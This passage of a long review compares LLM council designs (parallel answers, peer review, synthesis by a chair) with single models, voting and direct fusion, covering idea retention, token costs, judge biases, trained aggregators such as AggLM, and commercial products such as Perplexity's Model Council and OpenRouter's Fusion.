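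To compare the results, Krishnan had a model break every answer into separate ideas and group those that meant the same thing. Two judges rated the ideas without knowing where they came from or whether a final answer included them. Krishnan then counted how many of the good ideas appeared in each final answer.

Plain blending kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had, and the council kept 24%. With so few tasks, this is effectively no difference, so the reviews didn't protect rare ideas. The council kept about a third of the good ideas that several models shared. Krishnan concludes that peer review further favours whatever the models agree on.

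Picking one answer kept 37% of the rare ideas, more than either kind of synthesis. That is roughly what one would expect if three models each contributed a third of the rare ideas, since returning any one answer whole would keep about a third of them. The comparison still counts against the two syntheses, because a chair is supposed to collect good ideas from every model.

The measurements may also be unreliable, because the picker kept only 24% of the shared ideas. The picker returns one of three answers unchanged, so an idea that appears in two of them should survive about two times in three. Either there were very few shared ideas, as Krishnan partly acknowledges, or the method often failed to recognise the same idea in different words. Such failures would also affect the syntheses, which reword everything.

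The experiment measures which ideas survive, not whether the final answer is correct. Reviews might have no effect on originality but still help a chair drop a false claim, such as one about the red pigment in maple leaves. Testing this would require repeating the comparison on a large set of questions with known answers.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their different baselines. Misaghi and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues both found that several answers beat one typical answer. The eye-care councils did clearly better than their average member but had little or no advantage over their best, much as the council in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* nearly tied with Claude. Nobody has compared the eye-care councils with a vote among nine answers. On diagnosis, where the councils and their best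 members differed by at most one case, a vote might have done just as well.

The members' relative strength also matters. In the eye-care study, several models were nearly equal at naming the disease, so combining their work did little damage. GPT-5.2 was far better than its peers at avoiding harm, and the council did worse on that measure than GPT-5.2 alone. Among the debating teams, accuracy rose with the members' ability, not their variety. Even members from different companies can make the same errors, which limits how much variety helps.

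The task determines which simpler methods are available. A program can count votes when the answer is a number, an option or the name of a disease, but not when it is a treatment plan or an essay, because no two will be the same. Where votes can be counted, debate has rarely improved on them enough to justify its use. A chair is more useful for plans and essays, but so is carefully choosing one answer. For a long document, dividing the text may help more, as the grant reviews showed, because five readers who all overlook the same page add little to one.

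Difficulty affects how much any method can gain. The flagship eye-care council had the smallest improvement in accuracy over its average member, partly because that member was already right nine times out of ten. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because debate can't improve the answers of a model that already gets everything right. Their results may not carry over to the strongest models on much harder questions, where each model might fail for a different reason and a common mistake could easily win the vote.

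## What does a council cost, and which design choices matter?

A council of n members makes n calls for the answers, n for the reviews and one for the synthesis, or 2n + 1 in total. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price, because providers charge by the token and usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

The user's wait depends more on the number of successive steps than on the number of members. The members can all answer at once, and the reviewers can all review at once, but the reviews can't start until the last answer arrives, and the chair can't start until the last review arrives. Councils of four and eight therefore both take three steps, and one slow model delays everything after it.

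### Counting the tokens

The table is based on four members writing 1,000 tokens each, 800 tokens for every review, and 1,000 for the chair's answer. It excludes the tokens in the question and the instructions.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers | 0 | 4,000 |
| Four reviews | 16,000 | 3,200 |
| Synthesis | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| Whole council | 23,200 | 8,200 |
| Direct fusion, for comparison | 4,000 | 5,000 |

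If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a single answer costs 5,000 units, direct fusion 29,000 and the council 64,200. A single model could therefore answer about 13 times for the price of the council. Comparing the council's nine calls with nine answers from a single model gives the council a larger budget.

For n members, answers of a tokens and reviews of v tokens, the totals are:

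input = n² × a + n × a + n × v

output = (n + 1) × a + n × v

The n² term comes from the reviews, because each of n reviewers reads n answers. Going from four members to eight raises the review input from 16,000 tokens to 64,000, while direct fusion's input only rises from 4,000 to 8,000. A council of eight could limit this by giving each reviewer three answers, which needs 24,000 tokens, but an answer that happens to appear beside two weak ones would then rank too high.

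Real models use many more tokens than in this example, because they reason at length before they answer. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Claude Opus 5 used 24,035 output tokens per question for answers that averaged 5,333 words. The analysis and writing steps, which combined the candidates, together used 26,471 output tokens, compared with 8,642 for direct fusion. Most of the difference came from the analysis, which averaged 7,150 words and was longer than the final answer.

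The council used 70,413 output tokens per question and direct fusion used 52,584, both including the three candidates. The council used almost three times as many tokens as Claude alone and scored practically the same. Claude took 348 seconds on average, and the council's analysis and writing took another 480. Even with all three members working at once, a user would wait about 14 minutes for the council, compared with less than six for Claude.

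Wu and colleagues did not record prices. Their design avoids the n² term because one analyst reads the candidates once. It needs five calls for three members, and replacing the analyst with peer reviews would raise that to seven.

### Changing the reviews

Leaving out self-votes is the cheapest change. Gao and colleagues recounted the same rankings without them, and the winner changed in one case, but nobody has measured whether this improves a chair's final answer. A council can leave out self-votes by removing each reviewer's own answer from its prompt, which cuts the review input in the example from 16,000 tokens to 12,000 and stops that answer from pushing others down the reviewer's ranking. A version of llm-council on GitHub, also called *LLM Council*, works this way.

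Using a varied group of judges to cancel out the bias is less dependable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five judges from different model families with a majority vote among them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the vote significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, none of the reductions was significant on its own. Part of the remaining bias came from judges making the same mistake in an answer's favour, which leaving out self-votes wouldn't fix either.

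Shuffling the answers separately for each reviewer prevents the same answer from always benefiting from its position. Experiments on model judges support it well, but again they didn't test a council's final answer. Shuffling needs no extra calls, but if "Response A" is GPT-5.1's answer in one review and Grok's in another, a chair that reads the raw reviews will mix them up, so the program has to replace the labels with a common set first. The GitHub version keeps a separate key for each reviewer. Its README lists the answers and the combined ranking among the chair's inputs, but not the written reviews, so its chair would learn that an answer ranked last but not that the reason was the date of the red pigment.

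The order of the answers can affect the chair too. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the analyst read GPT's answer first, Gemini's second and Claude's third on all 100 questions, so nobody can tell whether the order affected what the analyst kept.

Of these three changes, lightly rewording the answers has the weakest case. It makes it harder for reviewers to favour their own style, but Mahbub and Feng tested it with synonyms and found modest and uneven gains, in comparisons between two answers rather than in a council. If a model does the rewording, it adds four calls, about 4,000 tokens each of input and output, and a fourth step to wait for. It may also accidentally change the meaning, a real risk in a medical or legal answer.

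### Choosing and instructing the chair

It is sensible to choose a chair from outside the council, because it has no answer of its own to favour. This reasoning is based on studies of model judges, and no experiment has compared a model chairing from outside the council with the same model chairing as a member. If the user doesn't name a chair, the GitHub version appoints the member whose answer ranked first, which then has to weigh its own answer against the others.

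The best member may not be the best chair. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025) tried six models as chair on five tests. Working alone, Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but Llama was 4% better at combining answers. Models that scored higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, tended to combine answers better, which makes sense because the job is largely to follow a complicated instruction. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model called Aya solved only 23–27% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the six other models solved 35–47%, yet Aya was a fast and accurate summariser. A council could therefore use a cheaper outside model as chair, provided someone tests it in that role first.

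Giving the chair the combined ranking means it doesn't have to tally the results from four long reviews. Misaghi and colleagues told their chair to follow the rankings, and Thorne and colleagues gave theirs the combined ranking, but neither group ran the same council without doing this. The benefit may be small, since the models in Xie and colleagues' experiment made much the same decisions after the numerical scores were removed.

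A ranking can also exaggerate small differences. When the judges in Margalit and colleagues' study scored answers from 1 to 10, they gave equal scores in 89,992 of 254,195 comparisons, or 35%. A reviewer that must rank two such answers puts one above the other, and a chair told to favour higher ranks may then treat the difference as real. The GitHub version adds a 95% confidence interval to each average rank, calculated by repeatedly drawing from the ranks the answer received. In a council of four members with no self-votes, each answer receives only three ranks. If all three are the same, the interval shrinks to a single point, even if the reviewers all made the same mistake.

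The largest loss in Wu and colleagues' results was of points that only one member made. A council could instruct the chair to keep these points, but their analyst had such an instruction and about half still disappeared. They didn't test a version without the instruction, so nobody knows whether it helped. A stricter procedure would list every claim found in only one answer and make the chair mark each as used, rejected for a stated reason, or unresolved, so that the user could see what the chair had left out. This is untested, and the list would use more tokens and make replies longer.

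Of these changes, only checking claims against sources can correct a mistake that all the members share. In the maple example, the source could be a botany textbook. The best evidence comes from Critique, a Microsoft product in which one model researches and drafts a report and a second checks its sources, fills gaps and revises it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports results on DRACO, the 100 research questions that Wu and colleagues also used. Critique scored higher than Microsoft's single-model version by 2.58 points for factual accuracy, 3.33 for breadth and depth, and 3.04 for presentation.

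Those results support having a second model revise the draft, but they don't show how much checking the sources contributed. The larger gains were in coverage and presentation, which a second pass might improve without opening any sources. The company also tested its own product, and it used an OpenAI model to judge a system that uses OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Training a model to combine answers

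Most councils use an ordinary chat model as chair and rely on the prompt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AggLM, for the role. They sampled solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers from Qwen3-1.7B and gave them, eight at a time, to another copy of the model. That copy wrote a final solution and received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

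They tested it on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, first with eight solutions from the small model used in training and then with eight from a stronger one.

| Method | Solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0 | 57.8 |
| Most common answer of eight | 42.4 | 65.3 |
| Untrained model combines eight | 41.5 | 65.7 |
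| AggLM combines eight | 46.5 | 68.9 |
| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7 | 74.1 |

The untrained model, which is in the same position as an ordinary chair, did no better than a vote overall. Training added three to five points, and the gain carried over to solutions from a model stronger than AggLM. The gain was largest when the eight solutions disagreed most. When most of them agreed, AggLM did about as well as a vote.

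The choice of training examples was crucial because the most common answer in a group is usually right, so a model can earn many rewards just by following the majority. Zhao and colleagues kept every group in which the majority was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. With the small model's solutions, training only on the groups with wrong majorities scored 41.7, almost the same as no training, and training on all the groups scored 43.0. A council's chair needs the same balance, since it must sometimes overrule the majority but shouldn't do so by habit.

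Later work also trains the models that write the first answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, point out that these models normally aren't trained with the combining step in mind, so they produce near-duplicates. Their system, ParaGator, rewards the writing stage if any solution is right, which encourages variety, and the combining stage only if its final answer is right. It did better than earlier methods of this kind on competition mathematics and science problems. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) trains one model for both stages by mixing plain problems with problems that come with candidate solutions.

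All three methods combine solutions from copies of one model. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) used three different models, as a council does, but trained a program to choose among their answers rather than write a new one. The program chooses based on how similar the answers are, how sound another model rates the reasoning, and how accurate each model was on earlier questions from the same test. It beat the best single model by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1, averaged over four tests of mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Some of the gain may come from using each model's record on the same test, but a user's question rarely comes labelled with the test it belongs to.

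Trained combiners are better supported by evidence than any of the prompt changes, at least for mathematics. But training them requires thousands of questions with known answers, and nobody has such a collection for treatment plans, book chapters or business strategy, where people most want a chair to write the answer.

### What companies sell

Commercial councils have mostly dropped peer ranking. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Model Council in February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. CIOL, a technology news site, describes it as a research mode that sends a question to three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then combines the answers and marks where they agree and differ.

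In Council, a mode of Microsoft's research assistant Researcher, one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each write a full report. Instead of merging the reports, a judge model adds a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Microsoft suggests that users choose one report or combine insights from both. Keeping both reports preserves points that only one model made, but gives the user much more to read. The feature is available only in Microsoft's early-access programme. The DRACO scores that gauravanand reports are for Critique, the default mode, so they don't measure how well Council works.

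OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, publishes more evidence for its product, Fusion. In Fusion, a panel of models searches the web and answers the question. A judge model then lists points of consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots, and a model writes the final answer from this analysis. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version that also records which models took part, so operators can decide which requests are worth the extra cost.

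Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, reports these DRACO scores from June 2026, all with Claude Opus 4.8 as the writer:

| Panel | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone, no fusion | 58.8% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus gained 8.8 points, but adding a second copy of Opus gained 6.7, so most of the gain did not require a different model. Thomas nevertheless sees the results as evidence for the benefits of diversity. The 6.7 points may come from extra research rather than synthesis, because each model had a fixed budget for using tools such as web search, and two copies could do twice as much. Thomas suspects that Opus would score higher with a larger budget. Testing a single Opus with twice the budget would have settled whether research explains the gain.

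Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, published an earlier version of the test on 29 May. In that version, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was much weaker alone, to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 left the total almost unchanged (66.0% against 65.9%) and lowered the score in six of ten subject areas, so a third model can add cost without improving results. Some models' solo scores also changed greatly between the two versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 40.6% in May to 60.3% in June, and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Changes in the test set-up can evidently affect scores more than fusion does, so small gaps call for caution.

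Web search can also expose models to a benchmark's marking criteria. OpenRouter's models came across DRACO's criteria online, so OpenRouter blocked those pages before running the tests it published. Microsoft's post on Critique, which also searches the web, doesn't mention such a block.

### When is the extra cost likely to pay?

OpenRouter's *Fusion* page prices a request as the sum of all its calls and recommends the product where "the cost of being wrong outweighs a few extra completions". This can be made more precise. A council is worth its price if:

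(chance that the council is right − chance that the alternative is right) × cost of a wrong answer > extra cost of the council

A council that gets four more questions right in every hundred is worth its cost when a wrong answer costs more than 25 times as much as the extra calls. If those calls cost 20 cents, the council is worth using for a decision where a mistake costs $50, but not for a trivia question. The flagship eye-care council had about a four-point advantage over its average member but no advantage over its best, so its value depends on whether the user already knows which member to ask.

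A council is easiest to justify when a question is important and open-ended, several about equally strong models would answer it differently, and nobody knows which of them to trust. It also helps if the user can wait several minutes and the models can look things up. Even then, direct fusion is the natural place to start, because peer reviews more than double the price in the four-member example and no experiment has shown that they add enough to justify it.

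A council is least likely to be worthwhile when one member is clearly the strongest, or when a program can choose the final answer by counting votes. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, a plain vote did about as well as a model that read all the reasoning on questions with two possible answers, though the model did better on two tests with more possible answers. Questions that require linking several facts may also suit a single model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached that conclusion after giving the single model and the group the same number of thinking tokens. However, its group of independent models was a weak form of council, because the members returned only their final answers, so the judge had no reasoning to compare.

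A council cannot supply a fact that none of its members knows. For questions that depend on such a fact, a web search is a better use of the money.

A program could decide for each question whether to use the full council, by collecting the first answers and paying for reviews and a synthesis only if they disagree. AggLM's results support this, since combining solutions carefully gained little over a vote when most of them already matched. However, the program would also skip the reviews and synthesis whenever all the members made the same mistake.
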